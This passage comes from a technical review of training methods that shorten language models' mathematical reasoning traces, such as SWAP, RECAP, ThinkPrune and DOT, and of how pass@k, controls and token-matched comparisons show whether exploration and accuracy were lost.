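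SWAP cut the average response length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on five sets of mathematics problems by 64% and raised its average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. Li and colleagues trained several variants of the same model to find out which parts of the method mattered.

| Training | Average tokens | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9,775 | 83.4% | 26.7% | 23.5% | 47.7% |
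| Length penalty on the whole response, no step scores | 4,251 | 79.5% | 29.8% | 21.8% | 48.6% |
| Step bonuses, no length penalty | 5,726 | 85.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 52.5% |
| Uniform penalty per step | 2,250 | 83.7% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 49.1% |
| SWAP's total penalty, split evenly among steps | 4,676 | 86.4% | 32.9% | 25.4% | 53.4% |
| SWAP | 3,486 | 86.5% | 33.9% | 23.3% | 53.4% |

The penalty on the whole response cut length by over 56% and lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.9 points. Li and colleagues conclude that it removed steps the model needed. They may be right, but the same model gained 3.1 points on AIME 2024, where one would expect reduced search to hurt more, and its average accuracy rose slightly.

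The uniform penalty per step lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and 3.7 points on AIME 2025, compared with the same training without a length penalty. But this variant also cut length by 77%, far more than the others, so the drop may come from how much it cut rather than from treating all steps alike. The even split of SWAP's own penalty is a fairer comparison, and it matched SWAP's average accuracy and scored 2 points higher on AIME 2025. Telling low-gain steps from high-gain ones saved about a quarter of the tokens but didn't make the model more accurate.

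A step's gain in log-probability can also miss its later benefits. A lemma may leave the answer as unlikely as before but become useful ten steps later. SWAP partly corrects for this by passing the scores of later steps back to earlier tokens. This gives an early lemma credit for the breakthrough it made possible, but it also gives credit to an irrelevant digression that came before the breakthrough.

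*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECAP, a method that judges a step by whether later steps use it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each trace without seeing the correct answer and labels the links between steps. A step may depend on an earlier one, take useful context from it, or merely restate it. RECAP gives the final answer a credit of 1 and passes it backwards along these links. Suppose the final answer depends on step 5, which depends on step 2 and takes context from step 4. If context counts half as much as dependence, step 5 gets a credit of 1, step 2 gets 2/3 and step 4 gets 1/3. A step gets no credit from a later step that merely restates it, and a step with no path to the final answer gets 0.

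RECAP then adjusts the credit by the step's gain in log-probability, much as SWAP does, and divides by the average for the trace to get a weight w. If A is the advantage that GRPO would give the whole rollout, each token in the step gets

(0.7 + 0.3w) × A

A dead end has w = 0, so in a successful rollout it still gets 70% of the usual reinforcement, which is far milder than a penalty.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RECAP gave higher pass@1 than GRPO on all four tests, by 2.0 to 3.7 points, with 8% to 31% fewer tokens. Dead ends made up 5% to 6% of RECAP's steps, compared with 20% to 25% under GRPO. The savings came from writing fewer equations, as the number of equations fell by about a quarter during training while the number of tokens per equation hardly changed.

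The most convincing check was to shuffle the credits among the steps of each trace. Responses were just as short, but average pass@1 fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. So the links between steps seem to capture something that matters for accuracy, even though Haiku's labels matched the majority label from three other models only 77% of the time.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B isn't a long-form reasoning model, and its solutions averaged only about four steps after RECAP. The drop in dead ends is therefore weak evidence about models whose searches run to thousands of tokens. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which does write long traces, RECAP cut token use on AIME 2024 by 26% compared with the original model, with about the same accuracy.

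RECAP can credit some failed attempts. If a model finds two candidate answers and rules one out, the step that rules it out supports the final choice. But if the model tries one approach, gives up and starts another from scratch, nothing in the successful derivation refers to the failed attempt. That failure may be the only reason the model tried something else, but RECAP would still count it as a dead end.

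### The hindsight problem

A simple example shows what can go wrong when training removes failed attempts. Suppose a problem has three possible approaches, exactly one of which works, and each takes 2,000 tokens to work through. The model can tell whether an approach works only at the end of the attempt.

A model that tries the approaches in random order always succeeds. It needs 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens with equal probability, so it uses 4,000 on average.

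Now suppose that developers take these traces, keep only the branch that worked, and train the model on the result. Every example shows a model choosing one approach and succeeding with it. The trained model learns to commit to one approach, but it still doesn't know which, so it uses 2,000 tokens and succeeds a third of the time. Running it three times costs 6,000 tokens, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

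1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27 ≈ 70%

The pruned model uses more tokens than the original here and still fails 30% of the time. This is because its attempts are independent and may repeat the same failed approach, while a search within a trace never goes back to an approach it has ruled out. Stopping at the first success would lower average use to about 4,200 tokens but leave the success rate at 70%.

The methods above would treat these traces quite differently. ChainPrune samples 16 attempts, and there is a 99.8% chance that at least one begins with the right approach by luck. That attempt takes 2,000 tokens, so ChainPrune treats it as the preferred response and the attempts that took 4,000 or 6,000 as examples to avoid, which teaches the model to imitate a lucky guess.

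SWAP would penalise the 6,000-token attempts, and most of the penalty would probably fall on the two failed approaches because they did little to make the correct answer more likely. RECAP would have no effect on this search because it only rescales the advantage GRPO gives each attempt, which is 0 when all the attempts succeed. On problems where some attempts fail, RECAP would reinforce the abandoned approaches less than the successful one.

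The loss in this example disappears if training also teaches the model which approach to pick. A model that always picks correctly needs 2,000 tokens and never fails. Pruned traces can teach this to some extent, because each one pairs a problem with the approach that solved it. If a substitution usually works on nested square roots, the model can learn to try that first. But if nothing in the problem indicates which approach will work, pruned traces can't teach the model which one to pick, however many it trains on.

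Better picking also makes search cheaper, which weakens the case for removing it. If the model's first choice is right with probability q, and it tries the other two in random order when it is wrong, the search costs on average

2,000 × (2.5 − 1.5q) tokens

With q = 0.8, this is 2,600 tokens, and the model always succeeds. A model that commits to its first choice uses 600 fewer tokens but fails a fifth of the time.

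The models trained with ChainPrune and SWAP may have kept their accuracy for at least two reasons, and accuracy on single attempts can't show which is right. Most of the text they stopped writing may have been repetition, with little search in it. Or they may search less but have become better at picking an approach.

Latent reasoning might make the choice unnecessary. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input without turning it into a word. A written word commits the model to one continuation, but Hao and colleagues argue that an internal state can hold several possible next steps, so the model can explore them in parallel. Coconut did better than written reasoning on logic problems that require a lot of search. However, holding several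 next steps at once is much less exploration than working through three approaches of 2,000 tokens each. Zhou and colleagues point out that token counts also understate the computation latent reasoning uses, because the model may do extra computation that never appears as text. Nor can anyone check latent reasoning by reading it.

### When failed branches mislead

The example assumes that a failed approach does no harm beyond the tokens it uses. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng and colleagues (2025) give evidence against this. They studied ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions and measured the share of each trace's steps that belonged to abandoned branches. This share predicted correctness better than trace length did. When they removed the failed branches from traces, accuracy improved significantly. They conclude that a failed branch biases the reasoning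 that follows it.

The editing experiment matters more than the correlation, which problem difficulty alone could explain. It gives developers a reason to want fewer failed branches in a trace, but it doesn't show that the model should never have explored them. An editor removes a branch after the model has tried it, while training on pruned traces teaches the model not to try it.

Removing a failed branch completely also removes the record that it failed. In the three-approach example, a model without that record would choose among all three approaches on every attempt and need 6,000 tokens on average to find the right one, compared with 4,000 with the record. A short note that an approach failed, and why, might keep most of the benefit of the search with less of the bias.

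How much bias would it take to make separate attempts better than one long search? Suppose that each failed approach in the trace multiplies the model's chance of carrying out the right one by s. The right approach is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the search succeeds with probability

(1 + s + s²)/3

This equals the 70% success rate of three separate attempts when s is 2/3. Searching within one trace therefore succeeds more often than three fresh starts if each failure lowers the chance of completing the right approach by less than a third, and less often if the drop is larger. Even with a larger drop, the long search beats a single committed attempt, which succeeds a third of the time.

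## How can one measure whether exploration was lost?

Most experiments on shortening report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, which researchers usually estimate by averaging over several attempts per problem. Pass@1 can stay the same while the model loses the ability to solve some problems at all, so a stable pass@1 doesn't show that the model lost nothing.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at pass@1. With 16 attempts per problem, model A misses a problem only if all 16 fail, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁶, so it solves nearly 100% of them. Model B still solves 50%. If training for brevity turned model A into model B, pass@1 would not change.

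### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k extends this calculation to any number of attempts, k. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem i in one attempt, and there are T problems, then

pass@k = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Nobody knows the true pᵢ, so researchers sample n attempts at each problem and count the correct ones, c. Simply putting c/n into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard unbiased estimator instead. It is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain at least one correct attempt:

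1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose 2 of 16 attempts are correct and k is 4. Of the 1,820 possible groups of four, 1,001 contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 45%. Putting 2/16 into the first formula gives 41%.

When n equals k, there is only one possible group, so each problem scores either 0 or 1 and the estimate is noisy. A reliable pass@16 estimate needs many more than 16 attempts per problem.

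Pass@16 is also the chance that a training group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success for GRPO to reinforce. It therefore gives some indication of what later training can find, as well as of variety across samples. But it doesn't measure how many approaches a model uses, so sixteen correct attempts by one method score the same as sixteen by different methods. If a model searches less within a trace, its pass@1 on hard problems may fall, unless other effects of the training compensate.

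Policy entropy is easier to track during training, but it can't replace pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a model trained with reinforcement learning until its outputs had the same entropy as the original model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

### What does pass@k show?

That experiment was part of a larger study of whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems. In one run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no length penalty. After 450 steps, pass@1 on 821 competition problems had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. In a separate test on AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original solved too. Yue and colleagues concluded that this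 training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

One objection is that a model given enough attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve a problem 1.6% of the time in 16 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Dragoi and colleagues gave an untrained model 8,192 attempts at each problem in a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, and it got every problem right at least once.

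They propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, pass@k weights every threshold equally. As k grows, the weight moves towards thresholds near zero. The average threshold is 1/(k + 1), which is about 6% for pass@16 and 0.4% for pass@256. On a harder version of the probability questions, the untrained model was well ahead of the trained ones when it had many attempts, but its coverage dropped sharply once Dragoi and colleagues required it to be right 2.5% of the time.

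A model that rarely solves a problem may still solve it by valid reasoning rather than by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to AIME problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, after removing problems that looked easy to guess. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one response with valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

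Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat the original model at every k up to 1,024. The result depends on another language model's judgements of the reasoning, which Wen and colleagues checked by hand. The measure could cause problems in experiments on brevity because it requires complete reasoning, so a judge might reject a compressed trace for skipping steps that the model didn't need to write down.

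In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but question what the fall means, because the total combines gains and losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Luck could explain some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 37% of the time.

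Their intervention is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Training on problems that the model sometimes solved already couldn't raise pass@256 much, because a model that succeeds once in eight attempts is almost certain to succeed within 256. Such training could still make the model's attempts more alike.

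*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses concentrated on problems that the original model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, but a training group of eight rollouts has a 92% chance of containing no success. Training on that group then has no success to reinforce, and updates on other problems can make the solution even rarer.

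*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an exception to this pattern. It varied both the number of attempts and the number of tool-use steps a model was allowed, and the trained model's lead over the original grew with more attempts.

The dispute is about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that the original model lacked. To isolate the effect of a length penalty, one can compare the pass@k of two models that had the same reinforcement learning, one with the penalty and one without. Both may guess, but guessing is less likely to explain a difference between them, especially at a moderate k such as 16. A fall in pass@k relative to the original model is weak evidence against the penalty, since pass@k also falls without one.

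### Equal samples or equal tokens?

Comparing 16 short attempts with 16 long ones ignores the reason for shortening. Suppose a long attempt at a problem succeeds 30% of the time, and a short one succeeds 15% of the time at a third of the cost. Three short attempts then cost as much as one long one, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

The short attempts win even though each is half as likely to succeed. They would break even at a success rate of about 11%.

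Making three short attempts helps only if something can check the answers, such as a program's tests. Otherwise, picking one of the three answers at random still succeeds 15% of the time. The short model must also have a 15% success rate on the problem in question, not just on average. If it always solves 15% of the problems and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 15% however many attempts it makes.

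Liu and colleagues used DLER, their truncation-based method, to shorten the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, producing DLER-R1-7B. On AIME 2024, the two models are almost equal at pass@1, with 55.4% for the original and 55.6% for DLER-R1-7B, but at pass@16 the original leads by 83.3% to 75.2%. However, the original's responses average 13,241 tokens and DLER-R1-7B's average 3,230, so four attempts by DLER-R1-7B use about as many tokens as one by the original.

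| Approximate tokens per problem | Original model | Shortened model |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 55.4% (1 attempt) | 66.7% (4 attempts) |
| 52,000 | 77.8% (4 attempts) | 75.2% (16 attempts) |
| 210,000 | 83.3% (16 attempts) | 79.6% (64 attempts) |

When both models get the same number of tokens, the shortened model is well ahead at the smallest budget and slightly behind at the larger ones, by about one problem or less. Its lead at the smallest budget depends on being able to check the answers, because the models tie when each gives only one.

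The result changes again if the budget is time. The shortened model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, and those attempts used about four times as many tokens as the original model's 16. However, running them in parallel on one graphics processor took 85 seconds per problem, compared with 221 seconds for the original's 16.

### Ways a comparison can mislead

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@16 gap of 3.3 points on AIME 2024 between a length-penalised model and its original, which is a single problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so a gap of one problem could easily reverse in a second run. Averages over 16 attempts are noisy too. If a model solves each problem about half the time, the standard error of its AIME score from sampling alone is 2.3 points, and the standard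 error of the difference between two such models is 3.2 points.

The choice of comparison model matters even more. DLER-R1-7B had 450 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics that the original model did not. That extra training might have raised pass@1 by several points while truncation lowered it by the same amount, leaving the two models' scores equal. The training might also account for the fall in pass@16. Liu and colleagues' main comparison can't separate the effects of training and truncation because it doesn't include a model that had the same training without truncation.

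A proper control starts from the same model and trains on the same problems, with the same number of rollouts and steps but no length penalty. The number of steps matters because pass@k at large k can keep falling after pass@1 has stopped improving. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, average pass@1 on two tests barely changed between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. With steps matched, the control uses more compute because its responses are longer, so a developer with a fixed budget may also want a comparison at equal compute.

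A token cap during testing can favor the shortened model. Liu and colleagues also measured pass@k with every response cut off at 4,000 or 5,000 tokens. DLER-R1-7B, which they had trained with a 4,000-token limit, beat the original model at every k they tested. But even the original's correct responses to AIME 2024 problems average roughly 8,300 tokens, so the cap must have cut off many of them before the answer. Such a cap is reasonable if users will face the same limit, but it can't show what the original model can solve. The original's eight-point lead at pass@16 was measured with both models allowed up to 32,000 tokens.

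Finally, a test can be too easy to show a loss. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a simple reward for correctness lowered pass@256 by 4.2 points on MATH500, where the original model scored 96.2%. The same training lowered pass@256 by 9.8 points on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems where the original model scored 78.5%. A test can also be too hard, since a model can't lose the ability to solve problems it never solved. The most informative problems are those the original model solves occasionally.

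### A short checklist

For any claim that shortening did or didn't reduce exploration, it helps to ask:

- Is there a control with the same reinforcement learning but no length penalty?
- Do the results include pass@k as well as pass@1, with many more than k attempts per problem?
- Does the original model solve some of the test problems only occasionally?
- How many problems does the difference amount to, and does it appear on more than one test?
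- Could both models write as much as they needed?
- Who wins at equal tokens, and could a user check the answers?
- Are there problems that the original model solves and the shortened one never does, however many attempts it gets?

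## When does shortening leave accuracy intact?

Developers have cut reasoning traces by a third or more with little or no loss of average accuracy. Four of the best results come from different methods. Arora and Zanette's length penalty compares each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a truncation penalty and tightened the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) had the model make up to 24 attempts at each problem but trained it on at most eight, usually the shortest. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), which cuts off only extreme outliers, and only on problems that the model solved on every attempt.

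The table gives results on AIME 2024, the one test that all four papers report.

| Method | Model | Compared with | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Original model | 16% fewer | 3.3 points lower |
| ThinkPrune | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Original model | 15,484 → 5,631 | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| ThinkPrune | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Original model | 9,463 → 5,301 | 40.3% → 36.5% |
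| ThinkPrune | QwQ-32B | Original model | 13,822 → 7,631 | 78.8% → 72.5% |
| Group filtering (highest reward per token) | Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | Same training without filtering | 13,300 → 10,600 | 77.7% → 76.4% |
| DOT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Original model | 15,498 → 5,151 | 30.0% → 52.2% |
| DOT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Same training without DOT | 6,879 → 5,151 | 51.5% → 52.2% |
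| DOT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Original model | 10,299 → 4,151 | 72.4% → 73.2% |

Reasoning could be shortened more on easier tests. Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used up to 37% fewer tokens on MATH500, with a 2.2-point drop in accuracy, and up to 65% fewer on the easier GSM8K, with a 1.7-point drop.

### How much of the result comes from extra training?

Hou and colleagues trained models with ThinkPrune on 2,470 competition problems. They didn't run a control without the truncation penalty, but their choice of models partly makes up for that. Over four mathematics tests, ThinkPrune cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average response from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and its average accuracy went from 56.8% to 57.4%. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning for accuracy, fell from 65.7% to 63.2%. QwQ-32B, which had also already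 had reinforcement learning, fell from 85.6% to 82.4%.

The distilled model probably still had easy gains to make, and these hid the accuracy it lost to the token limit. DeepScaleR's training raised the same model's AIME 2024 score from 29.4% to 40.3% and shortened its responses by 39%, without ThinkPrune. The pruned model scored 27.1%, so it roughly kept its accuracy only relative to a weak starting point. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepScaleR's training differed in other ways, including much looser limits of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens.

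The size of the losses also reflects how Hou and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep. From each run, they kept the version with the shortest responses whose accuracy on two earlier years of AIME had dropped by no more than 10% of the original score. On AIME 2024, the three models lost between 8% and 9% of their original scores, close to that limit.

DOT does have a trained control. Wu and colleagues had noticed that responses get longer during GRPO training even on problems that the model always solves, although such problems give it nothing to learn from. They suggest that training on hard problems makes words such as "wait" more likely everywhere. DOT therefore acts only when all 32 rollouts of a problem are correct. If μ is their mean length and σ the standard deviation, it cuts responses off at

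T = μ + 3σ

unless this would remove fewer than 32 tokens. A response that loses its final answer this way also loses its reward. If this happens to one response in a group, GRPO gives it an advantage of −5.6 and gives the other 31 an advantage of +0.18, where all 32 would otherwise have had 0. That helps to explain how DOT can change a model's habits while cutting fewer than 0.5% of its training responses. (With eight rollouts the rule would never apply, since no number in a set of eight can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean.)

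Wu and colleagues combined DOT with a fixed limit of 8,192 tokens on every training response, so the model was still under some pressure to keep its responses to hard problems short. When they removed DOT and kept everything else, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored almost the same on AIME 2024 but used a third more tokens. On AMC, it scored 81.3% with 4,851 tokens without DOT and 80.6% with 3,140 tokens with it. DOT thus cut token use by 25% on AIME and 35% on AMC with no clear loss of accuracy, which is the clearest success of the four. But almost all of the 22-point gain over the original model, and more than four fifths of the reduction in length, came from the rest of the training.

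The same experiments show how much a comparison with the original model can hide. Wu and colleagues also trained versions with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | AIME 2024: original | 8,192 limit | 4,096 limit | MATH500: original | 8,192 limit | 4,096 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0% | 52.2% | 43.1% | 84.0% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 62.6% | 54.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
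| 32 billion | 72.4% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.5% |

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the 4,096-token limit uses 77% fewer tokens than the original model, with no clear loss of accuracy. However, it scores 7.8 points lower than the version trained with the looser limit. Across all model sizes, tightening the limit lowers scores by 8 to 9 points on AIME 2024 but by less than one point on MATH500. Only the 32-billion-parameter model, which gained least from the training, falls clearly below its original score.

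The outcome can also depend on who runs the test. DLER-R1-7B matched its original model on AIME 2024 when Liu and colleagues tested both, but scored 4.5 points lower than the original when Wu and colleagues tested them.

The control for group filtering is a version of Phi-4-reasoning trained with ordinary GRPO. The control and the filtered versions were trained for 100 steps on about 6,400 mathematics problems, with the same reward, which already included a mild length penalty. On AIME 2025, the control scored 72.4% and the nine filtered versions scored between 68.5% and 70.8%. None of the differences is statistically significant, though a test on 30 problems could easily miss a loss of this size.

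Two results suggest that the gap is mostly chance. One filtered version scored 3.2 points lower than the control even though its responses were barely shorter (14,700 tokens against 14,800), so brevity can't explain its deficit. On graduate-level science questions and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, all nine versions scored higher than the control. The nine comparisons on each test share one control, so a control score that is high or low by chance shifts them all in the same direction.

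On AIME 2025, group filtering produced responses 19% shorter than the GRPO control's. Shrivastava and colleagues report a 71% cut, but that is a share of the length GRPO added during training. The control's responses grew from 10,900 tokens to 14,800, while the filtered version's grew to an average of 12,000.

Reinforcement learning can shorten traces even without an explicit length penalty. Arora and Zanette saw this on MATH500 and AIME when they set α to 0, and Zhang and colleagues saw it on MATH500 when they limited training responses to 4,096 tokens. In both experiments, adding a penalty shortened responses further. Arora and Zanette's model trained with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME 2024 than the one trained with α = 0. These figures are a fairer estimate of the penalty's effect than comparisons with the original model.

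### Are shorter traces more accurate?

Across a whole test, short traces are more often right partly because easy problems need fewer tokens. Comparing several traces for the same problem removes this effect. Hassid and colleagues did this in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) and found that shorter traces were more accurate on four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. Shrivastava and colleagues cite one of the results, that QwQ-32B's shortest responses on two competitions, AIME and HMMT, were about 2% more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31% fewer tokens.

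Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method for answering questions. The model starts k attempts in parallel, stops the rest once m have finished, and takes a majority vote among those m. With m = 3, the method beat a majority vote over all k attempts at every compute budget they tried.

Shrivastava and colleagues found a similar pattern in their GRPO control. On 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that it solved only some of the time, longer responses were more likely to be wrong. They also compared responses of different lengths to problems of similar difficulty. On hard problems, most models did best with medium-length responses, about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, and worse with the longest.

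The results for the longest responses may make long reasoning look worse than it is. On the hardest quarter of problems, the longest quarter of the control's responses averaged 27,500 tokens and were right 17% of the time. The test allowed only about 31,000 tokens, so some of these responses probably ran out of space before they reached an answer. The difficulty groups are also broad, so the longest responses may still come from the hardest problems in each group.

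*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. The earlier example of Qwen3-8B, which worked out the right length of fence and then abandoned it as it kept reasoning, shows how this can happen. But the researchers designed the paper's tasks to produce this effect, so the results are good evidence that extra reasoning can lower accuracy and weak evidence of how often it does so on ordinary problems.

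### Why good short samples don't guarantee a good short model

Even if a model's shortest traces are its best, training it to write only short ones may reduce its accuracy. Choosing the shortest of several traces leaves the model unchanged, so it can still write a long trace when a problem needs one. Training for brevity may make those long traces very rare.

An average over many problems can hide such a loss. Suppose half of a model's traces are short and half are long. On nine problems out of ten, its short traces are right 90% of the time and its long ones 80%. On the tenth problem, short traces always fail and long ones succeed 40% of the time. Averaged over all the problems, the model's traces are right 78.5% of the time, and its short traces 81%. A model that wrote only short traces would gain 2.5 points, about as much as QwQ-32B gained from its shortest responses, but it would never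 solve the tenth problem, which the original model would have a 97% chance of solving at least once in 16 attempts.

Short traces can also be accurate because the model was lucky. If each failed approach in the earlier three-approach example makes later mistakes more likely, the shortest traces are the most accurate because they happened to start with the right approach. Training on these traces helps only if the model also learns which approach to pick.

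Shrivastava and colleagues' results don't rule out that some problems can be solved only with long traces. On the remaining 28% of mixed AIME 2025 problems, longer responses weren't more likely to be wrong. Problems that need long traces would be in this group, which contains at most eight problems, some of which may be there by chance. The filtered models also became less reliable on a few problems. The control solved 21 of the 30 at least 70% of the time, while the four filtered versions with reported figures solved 18 to 20. This doesn't show that any problem became unsolvable.

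Training a model on its short traces tests the inference more directly, and the results conflict. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a model on short traces, which improved its accuracy, while training on longer ones gave diminishing returns. Arora and Zanette sampled eight responses per problem from their 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models and fine-tuned each model on its own shortest correct ones. They also trained the models to prefer the shortest correct response to the longest. Both methods appeared to do worse than cutting off the original model's responses at a token limit. The two teams used different models and data, so it isn't clear which result is more typical, but short correct traces evidently don't always make good training material.

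Arora and Zanette also prove that their penalty needn't reduce accuracy, assuming that the model can learn the best response to each problem independently of the others and that each problem has at least one possible correct response. The best model under their reward then always gives the shortest correct response. Such a model doesn't need to search, because it has already learned the best response to each problem. The proof shows that the reward doesn't favor wrong answers over right ones, but it doesn't cover a real model that has to search for an answer to a problem it hasn't seen.

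### What the successful cases have in common

When shortening leaves accuracy intact, the clearest common factor is that the model already solved most of the problems. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that could still answer GSM8K problems correctly after a length penalty had cut its reasoning by 90%, and suggests that the problems were too easy for it. Wu and colleagues applied DOT to Qwen3-4B with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which put little pressure on the model to shorten its responses to hard problems. Its responses became 58% shorter on MATH500, where it was already right 94% of the time, and 20% shorter on AIME 2024, where it was already right 73% of the time. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point on both.

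Wu and colleagues tested this factor by removing the requirement that every rollout in a group be correct. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 47.8%, while its responses became only 80 tokens shorter. On a problem the model often fails, an unusually long response may be one of the few correct ones, and cutting it off teaches the model to avoid what worked. Accuracy on AMC fell by only 0.9 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

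Shortening is also less likely to hurt accuracy when the deleted text came after the answer. In one geometry problem, Shrivastava and colleagues' control model computed the area of a triangle six times, whereas a filtered model computed it once. Deleting the repeats can't remove any of the search that led to the answer.

However, about two thirds of the text that filtering removed on AIME 2025 was work on solutions rather than checking. Shrivastava and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, label each sentence by its purpose. In one filtered version, text that proposed or developed solutions fell from 8,300 tokens to 6,600, and text that verified results fell from 3,100 to 2,300. They interpret the drop in solution text as the loss of unnecessary digressions. The small change in accuracy suggests that most of the lost text was unnecessary, but some of it may have been search that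 mattered on a few problems.

The cuts that worked were also moderate. Hou and colleagues shortened QwQ-32B's AIME 2024 responses from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss in accuracy, which fell sharply with further cuts. Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty, α = 0.4, lowered accuracy the most, and they suspect that responses shortened too fast for the model to adapt. When Wu and colleagues lowered DOT's threshold from three standard deviations to two or one, training collapsed.

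Tightening the token limit gradually may also help. DeepScaleR scored 36.5% on AIME 2024 when Hou and colleagues lowered the limit to 2,000 tokens in stages and 33.3% when they imposed that limit at once, with responses of similar length. Stages didn't help QwQ-32B, which scored 72.5% with them and 73.3% without.

Finally, many of the best results come from models that had been trained on another model's traces but had not yet undergone reinforcement learning themselves. These models produce more redundant text that can be cut, and further training can raise their accuracy enough to offset any loss from shortening. Wu and colleagues expect that the most heavily trained models will be very hard to improve with DOT and public data, because their policy entropy on public problems is already extremely low.

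## When does shortening cost accuracy on hard problems?

Most of the experiments so far used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In late 2025, DeepSeek released two versions of a much larger open model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the standard version had a length penalty in its reinforcement learning, and an experimental version called Speciale had a weaker one. The table gives their scores and those of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on eight reasoning tests, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

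| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16k) | 96.0% (23k) | 95.0% (15k) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5% (19k) | 99.2% (27k) | 97.5% (16k) |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2% (18k) | 94.4% (25k) | 93.3% (15k) |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 78.3% (27k) | 84.5% (45k) | 83.3% (18k) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3% (16k) | 88.7% (27k) | 90.7% (13k) |
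| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 2386 (42k) | 2701 (77k) | 2708 (22k) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.4% (7k) | 85.7% (16k) | 91.9% (8k) |
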